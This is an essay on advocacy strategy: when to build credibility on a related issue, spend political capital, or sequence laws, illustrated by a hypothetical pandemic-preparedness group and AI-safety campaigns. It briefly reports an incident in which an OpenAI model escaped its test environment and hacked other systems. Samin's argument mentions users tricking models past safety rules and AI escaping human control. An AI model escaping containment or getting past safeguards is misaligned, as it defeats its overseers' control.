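Cowen and Sutter (1998), in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, distinguish issues that depend on information from issues that depend on values. A surprising messenger can bring people together when they disagree because they lack information, but not when they want different things. The dispute over Bush's pension plan was partly about how much risk individuals ought to bear, so even an unlikely advocate might not have got far with it. An unexpected ally would help Ready Wards more with a minister who doubts that anyone could build an engineered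 pathogen, which is a question of information, than with one who accepts the danger and still puts this winter's patients first.

### What the four statesmen achieved

The article received far more attention than most such appeals. *Toward a Nuclear-Free World* (Shultz, Perry and colleagues, 2008) reported that Mikhail Gorbachev supported it within the month and the British foreign secretary Margaret Beckett did so in June. The four met Barack Obama in the Oval Office in May 2009, a month after he had promised in Prague to seek a world without nuclear weapons. In January 2010 Shultz and colleagues published another article, "How to Protect our Nuclear Deterrent", which presumably helped to reassure hawks that they still took deterrence seriously.

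It is hard to say how much influence the former officials had. Time's *Gorbachev, Shultz, Nunn, Perry Urge a Nuclear-Free World* credited Obama's call for a nuclear-free world, and his agreement with the Russian president to work towards it, with helping to revive an issue that had slipped off the agenda. Obama might have made the call without them, although having four former officials from both parties made it easier to defend.

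Policy changed much less than the debate did. The United States and Russia agreed New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in 2010. But The National Interest's *The Four Horsemen Ride Again* describes the debate over it as "difficult and bruising", and reports that Republican leaders afterwards had almost no appetite for further cuts. New START could be extended only once, until February 2026. The United States has never ratified the test ban treaty, which was on the 2007 list of steps and which Obama had promised to pursue at once. After Shultz died in 2021, Perry, Kissinger and Nunn still described the task as one for the future in *Building on George Shultz's Vision of a World Without Nuclear Weapons*. The four men's standing carried over enough to get abolition a hearing, and perhaps to help with one treaty. It did not win over the Republican senators whose votes the test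 ban needed, even though two of the four were Republicans.

Anyone who had followed Shultz's career closely had less reason than the newspaper's readers to see him as an unlikely messenger. As secretary of state, he had worked to protect Reagan and Gorbachev's shared goal of abolition, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *George Shultz, Nuclear Statecraft* (2021). A hawkish past was also not enough by itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2008) notes that Paul Nitze, who had helped to design American strategy in the Cold War, called for nuclear disarmament in 1999 at the age of 92 and was largely ignored. Unlike Nitze, who wrote alone, the four wrote together and across party lines, soon after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon.

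More importantly for the indirect route, none of the four had built a career in defence to earn the right to argue for abolition later. Their reputations were genuine, which is why they persuaded people. A group that planned the same effect would have to hide its interest in the target issue, and its surprising message would lose its force once anyone learned of the plan.

### Whether a second cause makes an emergency look ordinary

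Someone known for one urgent issue can also lose credibility on it by repeatedly commenting on others. The 2026 essay *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, posted on the forum LessWrong, criticizes people who campaign against catastrophic risks from AI for doing this. Its example is an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth in 2035. She testifies to Congress and founds an institute, but also posts constantly about zoning reform. Her views on zoning may be correct, but people will wonder how worried she really is about the asteroid and start to see it as just another political cause.

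According to the essay, a movement that wants treaties and regulation can't stay out of politics. But it distinguishes the politics that the goal requires from "hobby politics", such as opinions on immigration or housing, which use up credibility with people who don't already agree. It treats this credibility as shared by the whole movement. It recommends that safety organisations endorse no candidates, except perhaps over AI, that their public figures keep their views on other causes private, and that the movement cultivate supporters in both parties.

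The essay's main evidence is climate change, which became a partisan issue in the United States even though activists presented it as a threat to everyone's children. The essay gives three causes. Industries that stood to lose from carbon taxes spent billions of dollars over decades presenting climate policy as left-wing. The proposed solutions, such as regulation and international agreements, already appealed to the left. And activists took positions on so many other causes that wavering Republicans came to see climate policy as part of a package they disliked.

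The first two causes might have been enough to produce the opposition without the third. If so, more disciplined activists would have met much the same opposition, and the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of taking up a second issue. The essay has no data that could separate the effects of the three causes. Zhang's experiment supports one of the essay's recommendations, the rule against endorsing candidates, but it didn't test whether taking a position on an issue such as zoning reduces trust in *Nature*.

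One reader of the essay thought its climate story was too simple, because many right-wing movements have environmental aims. About half of the prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, favour climate action. Another reader argued that AI safety advocates should have joined the left instead of seeking support from both sides, because people with left-wing suspicions of business would have been slower to take jobs at AI companies. The author replied that the left would be an odd ally for people who fear very capable AI, because much of the left thinks AI does not work. The author added that Republicans held power and that some of them, such as Senator Josh Hawley, were worried about AI.

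A third commenter compared two activists. Greta Thunberg had taken up other causes and seemed to the commenter to have dropped climate change altogether. The programmer Richard Stallman posts about many subjects, but he posts about climate change almost every day, so none of his readers could doubt that he takes it seriously. On this view, audiences care whether a campaigner has kept working on the emergency and do not much mind what else she does. The author conceded that some people are less annoying than others but thought that each unrelated opinion still drives someone away. A fourth reply was that many people in the movement do not see these causes as separate, because they trace them all to the same failures of coordination.

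That last reply matters most for the indirect route, in which a group takes up the other cause first. If Ready Wards reveals after ten years that its main worry is engineered pandemics, the minister may well ask why it spent those years on hospital beds. The founders can fairly answer that beds and masks would be needed in an engineered pandemic too. A group that had earned its standing on zoning would have no such answer, and its silence about the emergency would count as evidence that there wasn't one.

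### Where transfer is most likely

The evidence that credibility carries over is strongest when the audience stays the same. Lobbyists who stay with the same politician carry that relationship from one subject to another, and people in Hollander's experiments had to earn and use their idiosyncrasy credits within one group. This makes hospitals a weaker first issue for Ready Wards, because the officials who buy masks are not the ones who negotiate arms treaties. Laboratory safety might be a better choice, because the people who write domestic rules for dangerous pathogens are more likely to advise on an international agreement about them.

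There is less evidence that related expertise helps credibility carry over. In the lobbying records, generalists moved between subjects more readily than specialists, so friendly listeners apparently don't require it. It seems to help with listeners from the other side, who have less reason to trust a stranger. It also helps the advocate explain why he worked on something else first. But knowing about hospital beds does not make anyone an authority on gene synthesis, and a group that claims otherwise risks being corrected by the foreign ministry's own scientists.

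A speaker who argues against their expected interest can persuade people who would not be moved by friendship or expertise. But this is difficult for a speaker with related expertise. When a group that works on laboratory safety asks for a treaty on pathogens, officials are not surprised and may suspect that it simply wants more of what it always wants. A hospital group would be more convincing if it asked the minister to move money from its own stockpile programme to the treaty negotiations. Better still, Ready Wards could look for a biotechnology executive who has independently concluded, against his own interests, that his industry needs the treaty.

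## When to spend political capital and when to wait

After three years of good work on hospitals, Ready Wards has some standing with officials that would help if it asked for a treaty. The founders could ask now or wait until more officials trust the group. By then, though, some officials who already trust it will have left, and the chance of a treaty may have gone too. Waiting relies on the third premise of the indirect route, which is that credibility lasts until the advocate needs it.

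### A balance or a skill

Many people picture political capital as a bank balance that falls with each request. Lyndon Johnson, who got an unusually large number of laws through Congress, thought his fell even when he asked for nothing. *The President's Legislative Agenda* (Pfiffner, 1988) quotes him as saying, "Every day I lose a little more political capital." If only requests reduce the balance, Ready Wards should ask for as little as possible until it asks for the treaty. If the balance falls anyway, saving it is pointless and the group should ask soon.

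Others see political capital as a skill, or a record of success, that improves with use. In *From Campaigning to Governing*, a lecture on Barack Obama's first months as president, Mann (2009) argued that early victories, reassuring leadership and better conditions in the country can all renew political capital. He rejected the view that it is a fixed amount that an election creates and later battles use up. The columnist Stirewalt, in *Will Trump invest his political capital or spend it?*, suggests that presidents can lose political capital because they expect to lose it. They rush to pass as much as they can while they are popular, voters in the middle turn against them, and their party loses the midterm elections. When the other party takes power, it rushes for the same reason.

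If this second picture is right, Ready Wards should make requests often, as long as it can win them. It might ask the health minister to send an observer to talks on laboratory rules, and later to let her experts comment on a draft. Each success would make the next request seem more normal. But a failed request would still hurt the group, which is why Mann recommended that a president begin with goals he can achieve.

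### What presidents lose and learn

The political scientist Paul Light studied the proposals that American presidents made between 1960 and 1980. According to Pfiffner, Congress eventually enacted 72% of those they introduced between January and March of their first year. The figure fell to 39% for proposals introduced between April and June, and 25% for those introduced between July and September. Light called this a cycle of decreasing influence.

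The fall may overstate the loss of influence, because presidents may send Congress their most popular proposals first. *The President's Honeymoon with Congress* (Dominguez, 2002) used a different measure, the share of votes in Congress that went the way the president wanted. For six presidents from Kennedy to Clinton, this averaged 86% in the first hundred days, 79% in the second and 70% in the third. The presidents took positions on a larger share of votes early on, so they were probably not just picking safe ones. The sample is small, and the effect was clear only when the opposing party controlled at least part of Congress.

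Dominguez also found that presidents who won by larger margins did no better in their first hundred days. This is some evidence against the idea that a president earns his capital at the election, since a larger victory should have given him more to spend. New presidents may do well mainly because they have not yet had time to make enemies.

Presidents become more competent as they lose influence. In early 1977 Jimmy Carter tried to remove a number of dams and other water projects from the budget, partly to show Congress who was in charge. He angered members who had such projects or hoped for them, and he lost. In 1981 the Senate rejected a Social Security proposal from Ronald Reagan by 96 votes to 0. In *Key to Success*, Light (2001) therefore advised George W. Bush not to hurry. Light wrote that a new president has the most influence with Congress but is least likely to know what to do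 with it. Most major laws since the Second World War first appeared well after inauguration day, often years before Congress passed them.

Lost popularity can also partly return. According to the magazine Pacific Standard, the political scientist Barbara Hinckley charted presidential approval ratings from Truman to Clinton. The ratings usually started at 60% to 70%, fell until early in the third year and then climbed some of the way back.

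Ready Wards has no inauguration or midterm elections, so it has less reason than a president to rush. Its staff will probably get better at judging what officials can accept, as presidents do. But its standing depends on individual officials, who change jobs.

### When the person who trusts you leaves

*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) measured what such a departure costs lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress, comparing those whose former employer left office with those whose former employer stayed. When a senator left, the lobbyist's revenue immediately fell by 24%, or about $182,000 a year for the median lobbyist in the study. Three years later, it was still about 20% lower. Revenue had not been falling before the senator left, so it is unlikely that these lobbyists were already in decline along with their senators.

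The loss was larger for lobbyists connected to more powerful senators. It was 36% if the senator sat on the Finance Committee and 31% if the senator sat on the Appropriations Committee, while lobbyists whose senator sat on neither had no clear loss. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues call such connections a "perishable asset".

About three quarters of the revenue remained after the lobbyist lost what was probably his most valuable contact. Colleagues brought in some of that money, and revenue measures what clients will pay, not whether senators listen. Still, the result suggests that a lobbyist's standing does not depend entirely on one person. A group with a good public record might keep more of its standing than a former aide does, because it can show that record to the next official.

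Suppose four or five of the thirty officials who know Ready Wards leave each year. If they all matter equally, the group loses about 15% of its standing a year. In practice, it may lose very little for three years and then a great deal when the minister resigns. It should not expect any warning. Lobbyists connected to a senator saw no rise in revenue in the months before the senator left, although about half the departing politicians retired voluntarily. Either clients did not know the connection was about to lose its value or they could not make more use of it in time.

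### Saving up for a larger fight

One reason to accept these losses is that a large reserve might be enough to win a fight when a small one would not. In *Inside the West Wing*, Langtry (2024) models a government that builds a "war chest" of political capital by choosing which fights to give up. The model has two stages, and each law matters to one interest group, which wants the opposite of what the government wants.

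1. The government can offer each group a deal. The group hands over resources that the government can use elsewhere, and the government lets it have its way on that law.
2. The government divides its political capital among the remaining laws. Each group sees how much it is up against and decides how much to spend on lobbying.

If the government spends *K* on a law and the group spends *L*, the government wins with probability

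*K* / (*K* + *L*)

A group that values the law at π gives up lobbying once *K* reaches π, so the government can guarantee any law by committing π.

Suppose there are 100 laws, each worth one unit to its group, and the government starts with 40 units. If it can't make deals, it spreads them evenly and has a 63% chance of winning each law, so it wins about 63. If it can make deals, it gives up 30 laws and collects one unit for each. That leaves it with 70 units for 70 laws, and it wins them all. The groups are willing to give the full value of their laws because they would certainly lose if they refused.

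This result holds only if losing a law hurts the government more than twice as much as it benefits the group. If the laws differ in how much harm they do, the government gives up the least harmful. Langtry's example is Obama's health reform. The administration dropped a plan to let people import cheaper medicines, and the drug industry agreed to contribute $80 billion towards wider insurance coverage. Its trade association was also willing to spend $150 million on advertisements supporting the reform.

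If losing a law hurts the government less than twice as much as it benefits the group, the government gives up every law and keeps the reserve for purposes outside the model. Langtry notes that this can leave society worse off. Advocates who keep collecting goodwill without a definite plan for using it risk a similar result.

The model is more useful for deciding which fights to pick than for deciding when to have them. For example, Ready Wards might stop campaigning for longer hospital drills if the hospital managers who dislike the drills would support the treaty. In the model, such a deal doesn't affect anyone's trust, but a real minister might wonder whether the group had ever meant what it said about drills. The model's reserve also loses nothing between the two stages, and no opportunity passes while the government is building it, so Langtry's government could wait as long as it liked.

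### A rule for waiting another year

A simple rule can add the missing element of time. Let *g* be the yearly growth in a group's standing from new wins, *d* the yearly loss through turnover, and *h* the chance that the decisive policy window closes during the year. A group that starts with a stock of 1 will have 1 + *g* − *d* a year later. It can use this only if the window is still open, which has probability 1 − *h*. So the group should wait another year only if

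(1 − *h*)(1 + *g* − *d*) > 1

Suppose that *g* is 0.30 and *d* is 0.15. If *h* is 0.10, the left side is 1.035 and the group should wait, but if *h* is 0.15, it is 0.978 and the group should ask now. The answer changes when *h* is about 0.13. Nobody can estimate the chance of losing a treaty on pathogens that precisely, so two sensible founders could disagree about whether to wait.

Opportunities to change policy often end for reasons that have nothing to do with the advocates. In the summer of 2001, Congress was seriously considering a patients' bill of rights, and George W. Bush was negotiating a guest worker programme with Mexico. After the attacks of 11 September, attention moved to national security and both efforts stopped.

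If *h* stays at 0.10 and nothing else changes, the rule gives the same answer every year, and the group never asks for anything. The table shows what happens as the group waits.

| Years waited | Standing | Chance the window is still open | Standing × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 90% | 1.035 |
| 5 | 2.01 | 59% | 1.188 |
| 10 | 4.05 | 35% | 1.411 |

Waiting ten years has the highest expected value, but in about two cases out of three the window closes before the group asks. The rule also assumes that four times the standing makes a treaty four times as likely, which is impossible if Ready Wards already has a 40% chance of success. Even if it were certain to succeed after ten years with the window still open, its overall chance would be 35%, so it would do better to ask now.

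Growth will also slow once most of the relevant officials trust the group. If *g* falls to 0.25 in the example, the left side drops to 0.99 and the group should stop waiting. The founders would have to redo the calculation every year to account for the new minister and the new parliament.

The rule also treats a request as using up all of a group's standing, although a successful one might add to it. It assumes that a window is open today, but the group may be waiting for one to open. It doesn't account for opponents, who may be gaining strength in the meantime, or for the chance that new hospital laws will make a treaty harder or easier to get. It also leaves out that only part of the standing earned on hospitals carries over to the treaty.

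In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord considered a similar question, about when people should work on reducing existential risks. He argued that people working close to the time of a threat know more about it, but that early work is better for choosing a direction, which can be hard to change later, and for gaining skills and recruiting others, since the benefits have longer to build up. By this reasoning, Ready Wards should train staff and get to know officials early, and settle the treaty's inspection rules when it knows more about the technology. But Ord was writing about labour, which nobody can store. If the group does nothing this year, it loses the year's work, but some of the trust it doesn't use will still be there next year.

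### The case for asking now

In May 2025 the executive director of the Center for AI Policy, the group that counted 406 meetings with congressional staff, argued against waiting and responded to three reasons for delay. He estimated that American AI policy had three researchers for every advocate, and he wanted to move money from research to advocacy immediately.

The first argument was that nobody yet knows which policies would help. He replied that some clearly would, such as making companies consult an auditor, insurer or another outside party before releasing a model that cost a billion dollars. He estimated that a strict version would cost about $1 billion a year for the industry and $60 million for the government. If such rules had a one in a thousand chance of preventing a billion deaths, and each life were worth $1 million, they would be worth $1 trillion.

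The second was that the advocates are not yet good enough. He replied that they can improve only by practising, because writing research papers does not teach anyone to persuade a senator. The third was that the movement has too few people with senior political experience. He thought that recruiters, training and guaranteed multi-year funding could fix this, since experienced people with mortgages are reluctant to join a group that may close within a year.

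He also thought time was short. Even a bill introduced that month with wide support might not lead to working rules until October 2027. If advocates first needed three years to build that support, the rules would start to affect companies in about 2030. By then, AI companies might be too important to the economy and the armed forces for the government to control. Delay would not avoid opposition either, because four large technology companies already employed 299 federal lobbyists and would notice an AI safety bill.

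His second answer partly supports the indirect route. He accepted that advocates who feel unready could practise on less controversial policies or in state and local politics, which is close to what Ready Wards is doing with hospitals. His argument about time counts more directly against the route, but only for people who share his view of how soon AI could become dangerous.

He believed that a polite advocate has little to lose by asking. This is probably true of a new, unknown group. A group that has spent ten years earning a minister's trust has more to lose if she finds its request absurd, but it is also more likely to get what it wants.

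Staff at a longtermist institute that had just started working with international civil servants in Geneva argued that a new group can't act urgently even if it wants to, because established officials want to see it last for a while before they take it seriously. They expected most of the institute's influence to come five to twenty years later. They also thought that officials under public pressure adopt whatever looks best at that moment, so advocates should have a proposal ready before they try to create that pressure.

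A group can prepare for a window without spending any political capital. The Center for AI Policy drafted legislation partly so that Congress would have something to use in a crisis. Ready Wards could draft its treaty while it waits and show it to a few friendly experts. If a frightening outbreak then made ministers willing to act within days, the group would at least have a draft to give them.

### Warnings that come too early

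An advocate who asks early usually has to explain why the matter is urgent. If he predicts a disaster by a certain date and it doesn't happen, officials will be less likely to believe him when the danger is closer.

In 2023 prominent AI scientists and company heads publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction, and political leaders began to take the idea seriously. One researcher who shared their concern worried that this had happened too soon. If the danger was more than ten years away, by 2028 people would have seen the benefits of AI and some ordinary harms, but no catastrophe. Politicians who had staked their reputations on the warning would look foolish and be harder to persuade again, just as the risk was becoming serious.

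Some readers replied that AI would keep doing impressive and worrying things, so few people would think the warnings had been silly. AI's rapid progress since then supports this reply so far. Another reader was less confident, because people who enjoy the benefits and see no disaster may decide that the warnings only slowed a useful technology. Ready Wards has a harder problem, because the public can't see engineered pathogens becoming easier to make.

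The credibility an advocate loses during a quiet period depends on what they predicted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ready Wards puts the chance of an engineered pandemic at 10% a year, while the minister's advisers put it at 1%. The minister considers the two estimates equally likely to be right. The chance of five years without such a pandemic is 59% if the group is right and 95% if the advisers are. By Bayes' rule, five quiet years would reduce her confidence in the group from 50% to 38%. If the group had said that a pandemic was certain within five years, her confidence would have fallen to zero.

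Even a correct forecast can therefore lose credibility for a while. The loss is much smaller if the forecast is modest. If the group says 1% a year and the advisers say 0.1%, ten quiet years reduce the minister's confidence only from 50% to 48%.

It also helps to give a reason for acting now that will still be true if the danger arrives late. Ready Wards could tell the minister that it doesn't know when someone will be able to build such a pathogen, that this may well take more than ten years, and that it can't rule out an earlier date. It could add that a treaty might take ten years to negotiate, so governments would have to start before anyone knows when the danger will arrive. If nothing has happened after ten years, the minister will have no reason to feel misled.

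Cautious wording has disadvantages. Journalists like dates, and a minister who faces an election in two years may be happy to leave a distant danger to her successor. A warning that no event could contradict also gives her no way to check the group's judgement. Ready Wards could add forecasts that she can check soon, such as how many companies will still be selling synthetic DNA without screening their customers at the end of next year. If these are wrong, she will have good reason to doubt the longer forecast too.

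## Whether a first policy win helps or blocks the later goal

Suppose Parliament passes the law Ready Wards asked for, with money for stockpiles, spare beds and a yearly drill. This may affect the group's standing, but it also changes the law and how much more voters and members of parliament want done about pandemics. The fourth premise of the indirect route is that these changes help the later goal, or at least do not block it.

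### How a partial win can block a larger one

A simple model of voting shows how a good law can get in the way of a better one. Place every possible policy on pandemics on a scale from 0, which is no protection, to 10, which is the treaty. Assume that a minister prefers whichever option is nearer to the level she thinks best, *m*. If current law is at *q*, the treaty is at *T* and her preferred level lies between them, she will support the treaty only if

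*m* > (*q* + *T*) / 2

With no protection in place, *q* is 0 and the threshold is 5, so a minister whose preferred level is 6 would support the treaty. If the hospital law raises *q* to 3, the threshold rises to 6.5 and she would rather leave things as they are, even though she is as worried about pandemics as before and thinks no less of Ready Wards.

A first law can also change how much protection she wants. If the yearly drills convince her that hospitals could never cope with an engineered pathogen, her preferred level might rise to 7, and she would support the treaty again. The law raises the preferred level needed to support the treaty by half as much as it raises existing protection, so a first win helps only if it raises decision-makers' preferred level by more than that.

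The model treats beds and a treaty as different amounts of the same thing. If a minister sees them as separate subjects, the stockpiles would neither reduce her interest in the treaty nor bring her closer to it.

### Policy sequencing

Climate researchers have studied how a weak early law can lead to a strict later one, which they call policy sequencing. Legal Planet's *What stands in the way becomes the way* (2018) explains that, in this approach, policymakers choose current policies based on the barriers to stricter ones later. Many economists think a price on carbon is the cheapest way to cut emissions. But its costs fall on a few well-organised industries, while its benefits are spread across the world and over later generations, so opponents can organise more easily than supporters. A treaty against engineered pathogens has much the same problem.

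California and the European Union mostly began by promoting clean technology and priced carbon later. According to *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, 2017), this order created industries with an interest in further climate policy and made the technology cheaper. *Step-by-Step* (2024), from the environmental law blog Legal Planet, goes further and recommends that the first climate measures generally concentrate on gaining supporters.

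Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2018), in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*, developed a more general model of how one stage makes the next possible. It has four kinds of barrier:

1. Strict policy costs too much.
2. Powerful groups oppose it, or too few groups gain from it.
3. Government lacks the expertise or the agencies to run it.
4. Other countries do nothing, so polluting industries can move there.

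An early measure that weakens one of these barriers without strengthening the others makes a stricter measure possible later.

*What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Germany's support for renewable electricity. In 2000, solar power there needed support of around €500 per megawatt-hour. A new law guaranteed producers a grid connection and a fixed price for many years, funded by a surcharge on electricity users. The money went largely to new manufacturers and investors outside the big utilities, which had been reluctant to change, and these newcomers became a political force in favour of the law. Meanwhile, solar technology became much cheaper as the market grew. The government raised its 2020 target for the share of renewable electricity from 20% to 30% in the late 2000s, and in 2012 it adopted a target of at least 80% by 2050.

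The policy then almost became too expensive to keep. The law did not limit new installations, and after a rush to install solar panels, the surcharge rose from €35.90 per megawatt-hour in 2012 to €52.70 in 2013. A household that used 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year would have paid about €184 instead of €126. After strong public criticism, the government changed the scheme in 2014 and later let auctions set the level of support. By 2016 it had also exempted more than 2,100 companies, which used about a quarter of the country's electricity, from some or all of the surcharge. These exemptions probably kept heavy industry from fighting the law.

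To prove that the first law made the later targets possible, a researcher would have to show that a barrier existed, that the earlier policy helped to remove it, and that the stricter policy followed as a result. Pahle and colleagues, who set out these requirements, accept that they are very hard to meet rigorously. They also note that by 2017 global markets, more than German policy, were driving down the cost of solar power.

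Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle (2020), in *Starting low, reaching high?*, looked for the same pattern in the European Union's emissions trading scheme and its renewable energy directive. They studied documents and interviewed 19 experts, and concluded that sequencing had mattered both within each policy and between the two. Early measures can also have the opposite effect, for example when their costs give opponents a reason to organise. But Leipprand and colleagues chose cases where they expected to find sequencing, because the EU had kept raising its climate targets, so their study can't show how often a first climate law fails to lead to stronger ones.

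### From one issue to another

Most of this research is about laws that become stricter on the same issue, whereas Ready Wards needs a law on one issue to help it with another. California is a closer example. The state acted on air quality in the 1960s, and on energy conservation and renewable energy over the next two decades. Utilities became used to environmental rules, and a renewable energy industry grew. California's first major climate law, on car emissions, came in 2002 and built on the state's experience with its Clean Air Act of 1988. In 2006 the state passed a climate law covering much more of the economy, and in 2010 green businesses helped to defend its climate policy against a ballot initiative. Pahle and colleagues call this broadening "ratcheting out".

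California's example is encouraging, but the state took about forty years to get from clean air rules to its first major climate law. The sequence also didn't require a plan. The people who first regulated smog presumably just wanted less of it, and Pahle and colleagues' model allows for sequences that nobody intended.

The hospital law would create beneficiaries too, but they might not be much help with a treaty. Mask manufacturers would lobby for larger stockpiles, but they have nothing to gain from making pandemics less likely. A law requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA might be a better first step. They would pay for screening while their foreign competitors did not, so they would have a reason to support a treaty that bound everyone. They would also have a reason to campaign for repeal, so Ready Wards would need to offer them the treaty fairly soon.

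### Opening with concrete harms

Some AI campaigners hope that public support can grow in a similar way. The 2026 essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, which a technology founder posted on LessWrong, argues that AI companies can delay, weaken or undo safety rules as long as voters are not paying attention. The rules therefore need an organised public behind them, and few people organise around the threat of extinction. The author recommends opening with harms close to home, such as the effects of data centres, job losses and chatbots that befriend children. Campaigns on these would produce incident reporting, independent testing and other measures that also help against extreme risks. The advice is for campaigns aimed at the public, and the author accepts that ControlAI, a campaign group, won over many British parliamentarians by talking about extinction.

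The essay relies mainly on a randomised trial that Social Change Lab, a British research organisation, carried out in March 2026. It had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. The essay reports these scores:

| Harm from AI | Mobilisation score |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
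| Human extinction | 14 |

The top score is exactly 100, so the index probably measures the harms relative to one another, and a score of 14 would not mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. But more than a quarter of participants did sign a petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more likely to act if a harm was happening now and affected people they felt responsible for. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) suggests that extinction scores low because people push away thoughts of their own death, find very rapid change hard to imagine, and have nobody to rescue in a story where everyone dies.

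Signing a petition during a survey is much easier than campaigning for years. Social Change Lab acknowledges in its funding proposal for such experiments, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, that messages that work in a controlled setting may not mobilise people outside it.

The essay's evidence from protests is weaker. It contrasts about 300 people at a London march by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, with a petition of over 1,800 signatures that stopped a data centre in Pennsylvania. But a participant's account, Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), describes thousands at a London march that month, which PauseAI organised with two other groups. The lower figure may count only PauseAI's own supporters. Whichever figure is used, marching through London takes more effort than signing a petition.

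The author also argues that worries about AI add to one another, citing *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. In the first and third experiments, the headlines about the threat to humanity raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

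Reading about extinction risk did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about it thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment found no such effect. So there is little sign that talk of extinction distracts people from bias or job losses. But the indirect route relies on the opposite order, with people hearing about immediate harms first and caring about extinction later. These results do not show that this happens.

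People who organise against a data centre may also stop once they have won. The town in Pennsylvania got what it wanted when the project failed, and the company could presumably build somewhere else. To test the essay's strategy, researchers would have to follow such campaigners for a year or two and see whether they took an interest in rules for the most advanced AI models.

An advocate can raise concrete harms and catastrophic risks together instead of years apart. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), a consultancy's study of American opinion, recommends a message that does this. The message starts with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describes an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, then catastrophic risks, and finally the regulations needed. This is closer to the direct approach than to the indirect route,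 because the audience hears about the catastrophic risks in the same conversation.

### Britain's Online Safety Act

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* uses Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 as its main example of a narrow concern leading to a broad law. Molly Russell, who was 14, died in 2017 after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm on social media. Her father campaigned for change, and a coroner later found that online content had contributed to her death. According to the essay, the law that followed was far broader than anyone had predicted.

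The order of events does not fit this very well. The government's *Online Harms White Paper* of April 2019 already covered terrorist material and disinformation as well as dangers to children. The coroner reached his conclusion in September 2022, six months after the bill entered Parliament. Two months later, ministers dropped planned duties on material that is legal but harmful to adults, while keeping the protections for children. Child safety seems to have done more to help an already broad bill survive, in somewhat reduced form, than to broaden it.

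The essay is more convincing about what happened after the Act passed. Ministers have added new priority offences, and Ofcom, the regulator, can extend its codes of practice without a new law. After people used the chatbot Grok to make fake intimate images, the government extended the Act to AI chatbots. In March 2026 it gained a power to restrict children's access to whole categories of online service. All this happened even though more than half a million people had signed a petition for repeal. The author attributes the Act's survival to cross-party support for child safety.

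Still, these extensions all deal with harm people suffer through online services. They do not stop a company from training a model that could escape human control, and the separate bill on AI has stalled. So the Act is good evidence that a regulator's powers can grow within an issue, but weak evidence that they spread to another.

American examples are mixed too. In 2025 California passed a law on companion chatbots and another on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Both passed in the same legislative session, so the first can hardly explain the second. California's privacy law supports the essay better, even though legislators rushed it through in a week to keep a stricter version off the ballot. Voters strengthened it two years later, and about twenty states have since copied it. A weak law passed to avoid a stronger one can therefore still be strengthened and spread if somebody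 keeps campaigning.

### When the stated problem looks solved

Mikhail Samin, who worries about extinction from AI, argued in *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* that laws passed for other reasons can make that harder to prevent.

1. Advocates persuade a government to regulate AI because users can trick models into ignoring their safety rules, or because models might help someone build a biological weapon.
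2. Companies spend heavily on these problems and solve them, or appear to.
3. The law has now done what it was for, but it does not prevent anyone from training a more powerful system that escapes human control.
4. To change the law, the advocates have to get officials to listen again, although the process has moved on since they gave their advice. Officials also have to accept that there is a second, much larger danger, and still want to help after learning that the advocates had worried about it all along.
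5. The advocates then have to persuade everyone else whose agreement is necessary, including people who support the law for its original purpose.

The fifth step could be harder than passing the law. Legislators may have agreed to wait for AI's economic benefits until models stopped helping with biological weapons. Once models stop doing so, the advocates would have to give legislators an unrelated reason to keep waiting. Ready Wards would face the same difficulty if Parliament filled the warehouses with masks and then heard that the real danger was in laboratories.

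Samin also warned that a government told about a danger may see it as an opportunity. If advocates say AI could hack almost anything, intelligence agencies may want it for themselves. An account of what engineered pathogens can do might similarly interest a defence ministry, so Ready Wards would have to describe them carefully.

One reader replied that even flawed rules get people used to treating AI as a dangerous industry that needs oversight. He defended this approach with a simplified example. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI will advance gradually, with warnings along the way. A strategy that has a 50% chance of working in that case, and none if AI advances suddenly, has a 40% chance overall, compared with 5% for a strategy that is equally likely to work in either case. The first strategy is better as long as the chance of a gradual advance is above 10%. Samin would probably reject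 these figures, since he thought that explaining the danger honestly was far more likely to work than people assumed, and that a little extra time would not save anyone.

Samin later added two notes to his post. In the first, he wrote that his views had changed somewhat, and in the second, that they had changed further and the post no longer fully represented them, though he still considered it useful. His argument is still a good description of what could go wrong, but it does not show how often this happens. It applies least to cases like Germany's, where each new target served the same purpose as the last, so nobody could say the job was finished when renewables reached 20%. The danger is greater if the law leaves out the advocate's real purpose.

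### What makes a first law easier to extend

Advocates can reduce this danger in how they write the first law. The evidence on how to do so comes from a few climate and internet laws that later expanded, so we can't tell from it how many similar laws stayed as they were.

An agency with discretion can respond to a new danger without a new act of Parliament. Ofcom's power over its codes of practice is an example. If the hospital law created a biosecurity agency that could add new pathogens and precautions to a list, Ready Wards would have to persuade only the agency. But the next head of the agency could remove them.

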